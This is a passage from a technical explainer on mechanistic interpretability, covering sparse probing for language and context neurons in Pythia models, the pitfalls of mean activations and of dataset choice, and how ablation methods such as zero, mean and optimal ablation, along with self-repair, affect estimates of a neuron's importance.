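### Choosing which neurons to test

Testing every neuron on its own is easy, but testing every group is not. A layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons and about 34 million pairs of neurons. Researchers therefore usually score the neurons individually and take the best $k$. Gurnee and colleagues compared five ways of making the selection:

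- Mean difference is the score from step 3.
- The F-statistic divides the variation between the two classes by the variation within them.
- Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the class.
- L1-regularized regression trains a probe on all the neurons, with a penalty that pushes most of their coefficients to zero, and ranks the neurons by the size of their coefficients.
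- Optimal sparse probing looks for the best group of $k$ neurons and, given enough time, proves that no other group fits the training data better. To keep it practical, the researchers gave it only the top 50 neurons and stopped it after 60 seconds.

They then trained a probe on the selected neurons and compared the F1 scores with those for randomly chosen neurons:

| Method | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=5$ | $k=8$ | Running time (seconds) |
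|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1-regularized regression | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

These are averages over all the models and all 100-plus features, using the best layer in each case, so they are not specific to language neurons. For single neurons, subtracting two averages works as well as any other method and takes a fraction of a second. The methods that need more computation do better only for larger groups.

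The score of 0.573 for random neurons is harder to interpret, because F1 depends on how common the feature is. Labelling every example as positive gives an F1 of 0.20 on the language task but 0.67 on a feature present in half the examples. The random neurons may also have been better than average, since the researchers applied the filter in step 3 before all these experiments.

Mean difference tends to rank units with large outputs highly even if they separate the classes poorly, a weakness that *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) describes for the units of sparse autoencoders. For example, suppose one neuron's class averages differ by 0.5, with a standard deviation of 2 within each class, while another's differ by 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Mean difference ranks the first neuron higher, but if the values are normally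 distributed and the classes equally common, the first would classify only about 55% of cases correctly and the second about 93%. The F-statistic corrects for this, but it scores 0.832, the same as mean difference. The problem therefore seems to have been small in the Pythia experiments, unless the initial filter had already removed the neurons for which the correction would matter.

Comparisons between methods can also mislead if each method uses its own classifier. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked the 768 coordinates of hidden states in a multilingual version of the language model BERT. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In some combinations, one classifier using a random or even reversed ranking was more accurate than another using its own ranking. Gurnee and colleagues avoid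 this problem by retraining the same kind of probe on the neurons each method selects.

Antverg and Belinkov also altered the top-ranked coordinates and measured the effect on the model's predictions. Their simplest ranking, by differences in class means, was not the best for classification, but it tended to select coordinates that the model used, more so than two rankings based on probes. This modestly supports using mean differences in studies that go on to ablate the neurons, although Antverg and Belinkov tested hidden-state coordinates rather than MLP neurons.

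The same method has since become a standard test of sparse autoencoders. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) bases one of its eight measures on it and focuses on $k = 1$, because a concept is easiest to interpret when it corresponds to one unit. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives "is this text in French" as an example task.

### What the mean leaves out

The mean doesn't show how a neuron's activations are spread over the passage. Suppose neuron A outputs 1.0 on every French token, while neuron B outputs 5.0 on French nouns, which make up 20% of the tokens, and 0 on the rest. Both output 0 on every other language. The two neurons then have the same mean activation on French text, 1.0, even though B responds only to nouns.

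| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over a French passage | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Maximum over a French passage | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Share of French tokens on which it is active | 100% | 20% |
| F1 score for identifying French passages | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1 score for identifying French tokens | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The share of nouns would vary a little between passages, but over 512 tokens neuron B's mean would usually stay between 0.8 and 1.2, well away from 0, so the probe would give both neurons a perfect score. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their averages cannot distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns or French verbs. The share of tokens on which each neuron is active would distinguish them. A later method for finding language neurons, language activation probability entropy, uses this share instead of the mean.

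Using the maximum activation instead of the mean would give A and B different values, but each neuron would still identify French passages perfectly, so a high score would be just as ambiguous. The maximum also depends on a single token. If neuron B responded to one French name in an English passage, its maximum there would be 5.0, the same as in French, while its mean would be about 0.01.

Tyagi and Heimersheim test two other options along with the mean and the maximum. The first uses only the last token, which is reasonable because attention can bring information from the whole passage to that position. This is risky for a single neuron, since neuron B would output 0 whenever the passage ended on a word other than a noun. The second is a weighted average that favors tokens with high activations, so it falls between the mean and the maximum.

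Studies of sparse autoencoders differ on whether to use the mean activation, the maximum or the activation at the last token. *AbsTopK* (2025) reports slightly better results with the mean than with the maximum across 35 tasks, including language identification, on passages of up to 128 tokens. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that the mean did substantially worse than the last token, but in that test the researchers rescaled the activations at every token to the same overall size before averaging, which removes any difference in strength between tokens. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) uses the last token so that the relevant information has already appeared in the text.

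None of these comparisons involves single MLP neurons. The mean is a sensible choice for language, which is evident in nearly every part of a passage, but would be a poor choice for a feature that appears in only a few words.

### How averaging strengthens weak signals

A neuron can also score well on passages when its activations barely differ between languages. Suppose a neuron's activations are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in French and in other languages, but the mean is 0.2 standard deviations higher in French. If French and other tokens are equally common, the best threshold is halfway between the two means, and it classifies about 54% of single tokens correctly.

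Averaging over $T$ independent tokens leaves the means where they are but divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{T}$. The accuracy becomes

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(0.1\sqrt{T}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For 512 tokens, $0.1\sqrt{T}$ is about 2.26 and the accuracy is about 99%.

Real tokens are not independent, because those in one passage share a topic, an author and often whole phrases. If the activations at any two tokens of a passage have a correlation of $\rho$, then $T$ tokens are worth only $T/(1+(T-1)\rho)$ independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes a large difference:

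| Tokens averaged | Accuracy if independent | Accuracy if the correlation is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 16 | 66% | 65% |
| 128 | 87% | 77% |
| 512 | 99% | 82% |

With this correlation, accuracy could not exceed about 84% at any passage length. A very weak neuron is therefore less likely to get a nearly perfect score than the independent case suggests. But the score still depends on passage length as well as the neuron, so results for 128 tokens are not directly comparable with results for 512.

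The strict definition of a monosemantic neuron concerns its activations on individual tokens. A high score on passages shows only that a neuron is more active in French on average, which makes it a candidate for closer inspection. Training the probe on single tokens would test the definition more directly, but it would miss neurons that activate under narrower conditions.

### Checking individual tokens

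Gurnee and colleagues dealt with this problem by recording each selected neuron's activation at every token and comparing the distributions inside and outside the context. This exposes both kinds of misleading neuron. The noun neuron would be inactive on 80% of French tokens, and the weak neuron would have almost the same distribution in French as elsewhere.

The context neurons they present passed this check. Their published examples are language neurons mainly from Pythia 70M, programming-language neurons from Pythia 1B, and neurons for the source of a text from Pythia 6.9B. Because the type of context varies with model size, the examples are unsuitable for comparing sizes.

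A further check compares a neuron's activations on the same token in different contexts. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", so a neuron that responded to the word itself would be active in all of them. Neuron 3108 in layer 6 of Pythia 1B is active on "return" only in Go code. Gurnee and colleagues made this comparison for every token, then looked at the tokens with the largest differences between contexts. They suggest that one role of such neurons is to help the model distinguish between uses of an ambiguous token.

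Holding the token constant rules out the possibility that a neuron responds only to particular words. A neuron that responds to a few common French words would be more active in French passages without representing the language itself, but it would not respond differently to the same token in French and in English.

The comparison works only for tokens that occur in several contexts. Greek has its own alphabet, so a Greek passage shares few tokens with passages in the other eight languages except punctuation and numbers. The neuron might also respond to particular words nearby instead of to the language as a whole. Averaging the activations for each token can also hide rare exceptions.

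### Problems that come from the data

Checking every token cannot correct for a dataset that lacks the right comparisons. EuroParl contains only parliamentary proceedings, so its passages have similar styles and topics in every language. This prevents a probe from identifying French by its subject matter. But a neuron that responded only to formal political French would score as well as one that responded to all French, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might have found a feature of style or topic. Testing the neuron on French novels or informal web pages would help distinguish the two.

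The choice of negative examples causes a similar difficulty, because each choice rules out only some of the alternative explanations for a neuron's activity. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a search for neurons that respond to politicians. If every example in the dataset is a person's name, the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for politics in general. If the negative examples are random tokens, few will be about other people, so the neuron might respond to people in general.

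Random negatives also explain why the neuron for paper titles had such a high F1 score despite its many activations on section titles. Suppose 1 token in 1,000 belongs to a paper title and 1.5 in 1,000 to section titles, and the neuron is active on all of these and no others. A test set with equal numbers of paper-title tokens and random other tokens would contain very few section titles, so precision would be 99.8% and F1 would be 0.999. In ordinary text, the same neuron would have a precision of only 40% and an F1 score of 0.57, because 60% of its activations would be on section titles.

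The language results have the same weakness, since French makes up a ninth of the EuroParl dataset but a much smaller part of the Pile. A classifier with 95% precision and recall on the EuroParl passages would have only 61% precision on a collection where 1% of passages were French, if its error rates stayed the same. Raw counts of activations on ordinary text are therefore needed alongside F1.

The most common way to interpret a neuron is to look at the examples that activate it most strongly, but this can be misleading too. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this with 624,712 sentences from four collections. Each collection on its own suggested a clear meaning for the unit they call neuron 221, but the meanings did not agree. The top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from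 one set of Wikipedia passages described events on particular dates, and those from novels mostly had characters taking out or handing over objects.

Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that strongly activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions, which mix all the coordinates, produced patterns in 82% of cases. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore no evidence that the coordinate is special.

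Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to datasets occupying separate regions of the model's representation space, and partly to nearby sentences in that space tending to have similar meanings. The sentences at the extreme end of any direction may therefore resemble one another by accident. The "neurons" in their study are coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, where there is less reason to expect meaningful axes than in an MLP layer. Their exact figures may not apply to context neurons, but their advice to test an interpretation on several datasets does.

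### How context reaches a neuron

These methods all start from a neuron's activations on a collection of text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) instead finds neurons in GPT-2 Small mainly from the model's weights, using only one sample text. The method also explains how a neuron that processes one position can respond to the character of a whole passage.

An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. At each position, a head gives a weight to the current token and every earlier one, and passes on a weighted average of information about them. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the weight on the token $x_i$ at position $i$ is approximately

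$$w_i = \frac{p_i\, c(x_i)}{\sum_j p_j\, c(x_j)}$$

The factor $p_i$ depends on the position $i$ and is the weight that position would receive if all the tokens were identical. The factor $c(x_i)$ depends on the token at that position. Both factors also depend on the token at the current position. Some heads attend mostly to nearby positions, while others spread their attention broadly over the preceding text.

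For the broad heads, the denominator is an average over many tokens, so it changes little between texts of the same kind. Its variance is proportional to the sum of the squared $p_i$, which is 0.2 if the head spreads its attention evenly over 5 tokens and 0.002 if it spreads it evenly over 500, so the standard deviation is ten times smaller with 500 tokens. Averages over long passages are reliable for the same reason, but here the model computes the average.

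Gibson therefore treats the denominators as constants and measures them once, on a calibration text with a typical proportion of very common words such as "the". The combined input from six broad heads to neuron $j$ then becomes a simple sum over the text:

$$\text{input}_j \approx \sum_i p_i\, g_j(x_i)$$

The number $g_j(x)$ is the contribution of token $x$ to that neuron, and Gibson can calculate it from the weights for every token in the vocabulary. Each token in the surrounding text raises or lowers the neuron's input by a fixed amount, scaled according to the token's position. Token order affects the input only through this scaling, so the neuron receives a summary of which words the text contains.

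Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The tokens with the largest positive contributions include "favour", "Labour", "centre" and "BBC", and those with the largest negative contributions include "favor", "color", "mom" and "GOP". The neuron was not active on the calibration text, so searching that text's activations would have missed it.

To find such neurons, Gibson selected those with at least 20 tokens whose contributions exceeded a threshold, and set the threshold low enough to get at least 100 neurons. Their apparent topics include astronomy, religion, elections, law enforcement and programming. The token lists come from the weights, so they are less vulnerable to the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues describe.

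The approximation is fairly accurate. Across 1,000 random web texts, the median correlation between the estimated and actual contributions was 0.95, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 14%. It does worse on unusual texts. On the Bible, which has an abnormal proportion of very common words, the method consistently underestimates the input to a neuron for religious text. Programming texts also have unusual denominators in some heads, so Gibson suggests using a calibration text from the same domain.

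These figures describe the six heads' contribution to the neuron's input when the current token is "the". They do not show that the neurons are monosemantic, or measure how well the method predicts the neuron's activation, which also depends on the current token and the other heads. The language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the topic labels from lists of tokens and was instructed to leave out neurons whose lists looked offensive or incoherent. Some of the remaining lists are mixed, such as one for sports that also contains swear words and other informal language.

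Gibson's method does not apply directly to the context neurons in Pythia. The method covers only the first layer, and Pythia's first-layer neurons receive no information from earlier tokens. Pythia also encodes position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, so a token's effect can depend on its position in ways the method does not handle. Broad heads may supply similar summaries to neurons in Pythia's later layers, but this has not been tested.

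## How ablation measures a neuron's importance

In an ablation experiment, researchers replace a neuron's activation at every token with a value that carries no information about the input. The weights and text are the same as in a normal run, so any difference in loss comes from the replacement.

### The rise in loss

Let $L_C$ be the model's average loss on a class of text $C$, such as French, and let $L_C(a_i \leftarrow v)$ be its loss on the same text when neuron $i$ always outputs $v$. The effect of the ablation is

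$$\Delta L_C = L_C(a_i \leftarrow v) - L_C$$

in nats per token, or $100 \times \Delta L_C / L_C$ as a percentage. If the loss on French goes from 2.50 to 2.60, the rise is 0.10 nats, or 4%. The result can also be negative, which means that the model predicts the text better without the neuron.

Some researchers, including Li and Janson (2024) in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's instead of with the actual next token. A change in the predictions then counts as damage even if it favours the correct token.

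### Specificity and controls

Specificity compares how much ablating a neuron raises the loss inside a context, such as French text, with how much it raises the loss outside it. A rise on French text alone does not show that the neuron matters for French in particular, since the loss might rise just as much on all other text. If ablation raises the loss by 0.10 nats on French and 0.002 nats on other languages, the difference is 0.098 nats and the ratio is 50. The ratio is unstable when the outside rise is close to zero. With an outside rise of 0.001 nats it would be 100, although the neuron's behaviour would be practically the same. Reporting both rises is clearer.

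Replacing any activation can do some damage, so researchers also need to ablate random neurons for comparison. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) show how much this control matters in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters and 67 grammatical phenomena, such as agreement between subject and verb. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of units whose activations differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then set these units to zero and measured how often the model still gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair.

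Ablating the chosen 1% of units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61%, compared with 1.68% for a random 1%. Ablating the chosen 5% lowered it by 15.17%, compared with 12.72% for a random 5%. The larger ablation of chosen units did about twice as much damage, but most of that damage had little to do with which units were chosen.

A random neuron can be a weak control for a candidate French neuron. If it is inactive on French text, setting it to zero there changes nothing. A stronger control uses neurons from the same layer that are about as active on French as the candidate, but just as active on other text. A researcher who ablates hundreds of neurons and reports the one with the largest effect should measure that effect again on new text, because the largest of many noisy measurements is usually an overestimate.

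### Choosing the replacement value

Researchers use five main replacement values. The table applies each to an imaginary neuron that outputs 2 on every French token and 0 on all other tokens, in a dataset where 1% of the text is French.

| Method | Replacement | Value for the French neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The neuron's average over a reference text | 0.02 over the whole collection, 2 over French text |
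| Resampling | The neuron's activation on another input | Usually 0, occasionally 2 |
| Peak ablation | The neuron's most common value | 0 |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that gives the lowest loss | Depends on the test text |

Setting an MLP neuron's output to zero is a natural way to ablate it, because an inactive neuron already outputs something close to zero. This reasoning doesn't apply to a coordinate of the residual stream, which has no inactive value.

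The choice of reference text can decide the result of mean ablation. For example, if a neuron outputs 2 on French text, fixing it at its average over French text leaves the signal for French in place. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, avoid this problem when studying neurons for German by fixing each neuron at its average on English text.

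### Lost information and misleading values

Replacing an activation can do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the neuron was carrying, and it is the only part of the damage that measures what the neuron contributes. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which can make the model process the text as if it were a different text. The false information can also conflict with the other neurons' activations, producing combinations that never occurred in training and that the model has not learned to handle.

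A small example separates the two. Suppose that a model has to guess whether a passage is French or English, that both are equally common, and that the French neuron is its only evidence. The model gives French a probability of 99% when the neuron outputs 2, 50% when it outputs 1, and 1% when it outputs 0. Its normal loss is 0.01 nats, and ablation raises it as follows:

| Replacement | Rise on French | Rise on English | Average rise |
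|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation, or the English mean) | 4.60 | 0 | 2.30 |
| 1 (the mean over both languages) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 (the French mean) | 0 | 4.60 | 2.30 |
| 0 or 2 at random (resampling) | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Without any evidence of which language a passage is in, the best the model can do is give each language a probability of 50%, which raises the average loss by 0.68 nats. Zero ablation raises it by 2.30 nats. Deletion accounts for 0.68 of these, and the other 1.61 or so come from spoofing, because the model receives a signal that every passage is English.

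How specific a neuron appears also depends on the value that replaces its activation. The same neuron appears to matter only for French in the first row, equally for both languages in the second, and only for English in the third. When the replacement is the neuron's usual value on other text, the method largely guarantees that loss on that text will rise only slightly. Finding that ablating a context neuron harms only its own context is therefore weaker evidence of specificity than it seems, though the size of the loss increase in that context is still informative.

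Optimal ablation is Li and Janson's attempt to keep spoofing to a minimum. For a component with normal value $A(x)$ on input $x$, they choose the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_A(x,a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $D$ is the test text. No other replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower average loss. Even a random replacement gives only an average of the losses from different constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Any extra damage from another method must therefore be spoofing, since every one of these methods removes all the component's information about the input.

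Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which the model must work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, the rise in loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the rise under zero ablation, 33.0% of the rise under mean ablation and 17.7% of the rise under resampling. Their argument implies that most of the rise under the older methods came from spoofing. The proportions could be quite different for a single neuron, since these are large components tested on one narrow task.

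Finding the optimal constant requires a search. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the component's mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. For a single neuron, the constant is just one number, so a researcher could try a range of values and plot the loss.

Optimal ablation can make a context neuron appear unimportant when the test text contains only that context. If the text is entirely French, the best constant in the example is 2 and the measured rise in loss is zero, so the French neuron would appear to do nothing for French. The test text needs to include other languages for the neuron's information to have any value.

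### How much the choice matters in practice

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed peak ablation. They reason that a unit has a default value and departs from it when it detects something, so a replacement further from the default adds more noise. They tested this on coordinates inside attention heads, which they call attention neurons, by ablating a random half of them and measuring the loss on 100,000 tokens of the Pile:

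| Replacement | Loss, OPT 1.3B | Loss, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.24 | 1.89 |
| Most common value | 2.93 | 2.35 |
| Mean | 3.09 | 2.43 |
| Zero | 3.19 | 2.49 |
| Values from random text (three versions) | 4.26–4.89 | 4.52–5.88 |

Resampling was clearly the most harmful. The results of the other three methods differed by about as much as the results of different random selections. Most of these coordinates have roughly symmetric distributions centred on zero, so their mean and their most common value are both close to zero. MLP neurons are less symmetric because of their nonlinearity, which is why Pochinkov and colleagues left them out.

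Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a similar result in their grammar experiments when they repeated the ablations, replacing activations with their mean instead of zero. The correlation between the drops in accuracy from the two methods was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five of the seven models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In those five models, the mean activations were close to zero, so the two methods made almost the same replacement. GPT-2's means were often far from zero, and the choice of method made a considerable difference there.

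Switching from zero to mean ablation changed the result for random units, the control, more than for the selected units. Under mean ablation, accuracy fell by 7.88% for the selected units and 5.82% for random ones, so the gap between them shrank from about 6 points to about 2. Because the two methods give nearly the same results in five of the models, most of the extra accuracy loss from ablating random units probably came from the other two.

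These units are coordinates of the residual stream and the measure is accuracy, so the figures do not apply to the effect of ablating MLP neurons on loss. But they show that a selected group of units can look much more important than a random group under one method and only slightly more important under another.

### Direct and indirect effects

A neuron can affect a prediction directly, through the vector it adds to the residual stream, or indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Researchers separate the two by saving the outputs of the later layers from one run and inserting them into another, which they call caching and patching. The procedure that Quirke and colleagues use follows McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*:

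1. Run the model normally and save the outputs of all later layers.
2. Run it with the neuron ablated and save the later layers' outputs again. The rise in loss is the total effect.
3. Ablate the neuron, but give the later layers their normal outputs from step 1. They can no longer respond to the ablation, so the rise in loss is the direct effect.
4. Leave the neuron intact, but give the later layers their outputs from step 2. The rise in loss is the indirect effect.

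If $a$ and $\tilde a$ are the neuron's normal and replacement values, and $m$ and $\tilde m$ are the later layers' outputs in the first two runs, then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= L(\tilde a, \tilde m) - L(a, m)\\
\text{direct} &= L(\tilde a, m) - L(a, m)\\
\text{indirect} &= L(a, \tilde m) - L(a, m)
\end{aligned}$$

The direct effect occurs only at the token position where the neuron is active, because only attention can move information to another position. For a context neuron that detects a language, a large direct effect suggests that the neuron raises the probability of words common in that language, while a large indirect effect suggests that later neurons use its output.

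The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total, because the change in loss is not proportional to the change in the logits. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens and the correct one has a logit 2 higher than the other, which gives a loss of 0.13 nats. If the direct and indirect paths each supply 1 of this lead, removing either path raises the loss by 0.19 nats. Removing both raises it by 0.57 nats, which is more than the 0.37 obtained by adding the two separate increases.

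### Duplicate neurons

A small rise in loss can mean that the neuron does little, or that something else does the same job. In the simplest case, two neurons are duplicates. Suppose neurons A and B each output 1 on French text and 0 elsewhere, and together give the correct token its lead of 2. In one version of the model, each neuron adds 1 to the lead. In another, a later neuron adds the full 2 whenever A, B or both are active.

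| Neurons ablated | Rise in loss if A and B add up | Rise in loss if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.19 | 0 |
| B only | 0.19 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.57 | 0.57 |

When either of two neurons is enough on its own, ablating them one at a time makes both look useless, even though the model needs at least one of them. When their contributions add up, single ablations still show only two thirds of the effect of ablating both together.

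As with probes, testing every pair is impractical. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method that takes less computation. It first removes a chosen set of components, then ranks the others by how much their own ablation effects grow. In the second version of the example, the effect of ablating B grows from 0 to 0.57 nats after A is removed. The paper also proves that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. On the task that Li and Janson used, the method found attention heads that earlier research had identified as backups.

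### Self-repair

Later layers can also compensate for a missing component without duplicating it. McGrath and colleagues found this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that require recalling a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. They replaced the output of one whole layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the intact model's most likely token.

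Ablating an attention layer that strongly raised a token's logit often made a later attention layer raise it more. Some later MLP layers that lowered the logit in the intact model lowered it less after the ablation. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that directly contributed 1 logit would therefore appear to contribute only 0.3.

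Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same phenomenon for single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of the Pile. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

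Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the original effect, so the prediction improved. The average rise in loss can therefore be close to zero even when the loss on individual tokens rises or falls substantially.

Part of the compensation comes from LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual stream before the unembedding. It divides the stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a component usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and all the remaining logits grow:

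$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21 even though no other component changes its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they consider the figure rough. For one head in Pythia-160M, zero ablation shortened the residual stream on all of the tokens where the head mattered most, while resampling did so on 91% of them. Rushing and Nanda therefore recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the LayerNorm scale fixed.

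Another part of the apparent repair comes from neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier components. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It looks like repair, but the neuron has only stopped cancelling the head's output.

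Two 2026 papers add support for this explanation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes apparent self-repair to opposition already present in the intact model, which ablation releases. On this account, zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling differ in how much of the original signal they remove, and so in how much opposition they release. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues found such opposition in ordinary use. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, scaling the correction to the size of that contribution. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2 or Phi, and they did not test Pythia.

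Reduced opposition from other components may be only part of the explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that removed the first ten retrieval heads, a type of attention head, from Pythia-410M one at a time. Heads that suppress copied tokens gradually stopped doing so, as this explanation predicts, but the net contribution of backup heads also increased.

The exact figures from these experiments may not apply to single MLP neurons, which usually write much less to the residual stream than a head or layer does. McGrath et al. and Rushing and Nanda also measured only the repair of direct effects, so their results don't show how well a model compensates for a neuron that works mainly through later layers. Caching and patching offers a partial check, because if a neuron's total effect is smaller than its direct effect, later layers have made up for some of the damage.

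### What a large rise does not show

A large rise in loss shows that the model, as trained, predicts worse when the neuron outputs the replacement value, but not that the neuron is monosemantic. Ablating a neuron that responds to both French and chemistry would also raise the loss on French, and a researcher who tested only languages would miss its second role.

The rise in loss after ablation shows that information about French passes through the neuron, but not that the neuron recognises French by itself. Earlier attention heads and neurons may do that work and pass the result through this one neuron, so the computation may be spread over many components.

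An average can also mislead about how the damage is distributed. A rise of 0.24 nats might mean that every French token becomes slightly harder to predict, or that 5% of the tokens become harder by 4.8 nats each while the rest stay the same. The second case would suggest that the neuron has a much narrower role. Comparing the loss token by token distinguishes the two.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn a selective neuron in the first place. Ablation removes the neuron from a network that was trained with it, but another network might have spread the same information over many neurons and predicted just as well. Testing whether the selective neuron was needed requires changing the training.

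They also propose a stricter test for trained networks. If neurons matter because they are selective, ablating a more selective neuron should do more damage on text containing its feature. Researchers should also ablate combinations of neurons that represent the same feature. If removing such a combination does more damage than removing any single neuron, the network relies more on the distributed representation, even if the single neuron's effect is large.

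## Loss after switching off one context neuron

Gurnee and colleagues ablated three of the context neurons they had found: one for French text, one for code in the programming language Go, and one for US patents. They used zero ablation and measured the change in loss separately for each type of text.

Ablating each of the three neurons raised the loss in that neuron's own context and hardly changed it in the others. Ablating the French neuron in Pythia 70M raised the loss by an average of 8% per French passage. The researchers plot the results for Go and the patents but give no numbers in the text.

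An 8% rise in loss is large for one neuron out of 12,288. The paper's text doesn't state the starting loss, but if it were 3 nats, the rise would be 0.24 nats per French token. Some of the rise may come from setting the neuron's output to 0, which wrongly indicates to later layers that French text is not French.

The small changes in other contexts are less informative, because the neuron's output there is usually close to 0 already. The averages could also hide some damage, such as worse predictions after French names in English text.

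Gurnee and colleagues do not report a control, such as the effect of ablating random neurons from the same layer. Ablating any neuron with a high output on French might therefore have caused some of the 8% increase. The contrast between contexts makes up for the missing control a little, because ablating a neuron that was active on all text would probably have raised the loss on all of it.

### A smaller effect in a larger model

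In Pythia 6.9B, ablating one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The two models differ in many ways:

| | Pythia 70M | Pythia 6.9B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss after ablating one neuron | 8% | 0.2% | 40 |
| Neurons | 12,288 | 524,288 | 43 |
| Parameters | 70 million | 6.9 billion | 99 |
| Layers | 6 | 32 | 5 |
| Width of residual stream | 512 | 4,096 | 8 |

The effect is about 40 times smaller in a model with about 43 times as many neurons. Two data points can't establish how the effect scales with model size. They are consistent with an effect inversely proportional to the number of neurons, but an effect that fell with the 0.8 power of the number of parameters would fit equally well. The 8% and 0.2% figures are also rounded, so the unrounded ratio could be anything from about 30 to 57.

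The two figures may describe different kinds of neuron. Gurnee and colleagues don't name the neuron behind the 0.2% figure, but the context neurons they present from Pythia 6.9B identify the source of a text, so it is probably the patent neuron. If so, the two neurons differ in the feature they detect as well as in the size of their models. Knowing that a text is in French affects which words are plausible at nearly every position, while knowing that an English text is a patent may affect fewer predictions. The patent neuron might therefore have a smaller effect than the French one even in a model of the same size.

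Percentage increases understate the difference between the models in absolute terms, because larger models start from a lower loss. If the small model started at 3 nats and the large one at 2, increases of 8% and 0.2% would be 0.24 and 0.004 nats, a ratio of 60 instead of 40.

Even so, 0.2% is probably far more than an average neuron contributes. Suppose that removing every neuron in Pythia 6.9B raised the loss from 2 nats to 10.8, the value for random guessing, and that the neurons' effects added up. Each neuron would then account for about 0.00002 nats on average, while the ablated neuron accounts for about 0.004, over 200 times as much. This is only a rough estimate, because neurons' effects do not add up in this way.

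### What could explain the difference

Assuming that the effect of a context neuron really does shrink in larger models, there are at least three possible reasons.

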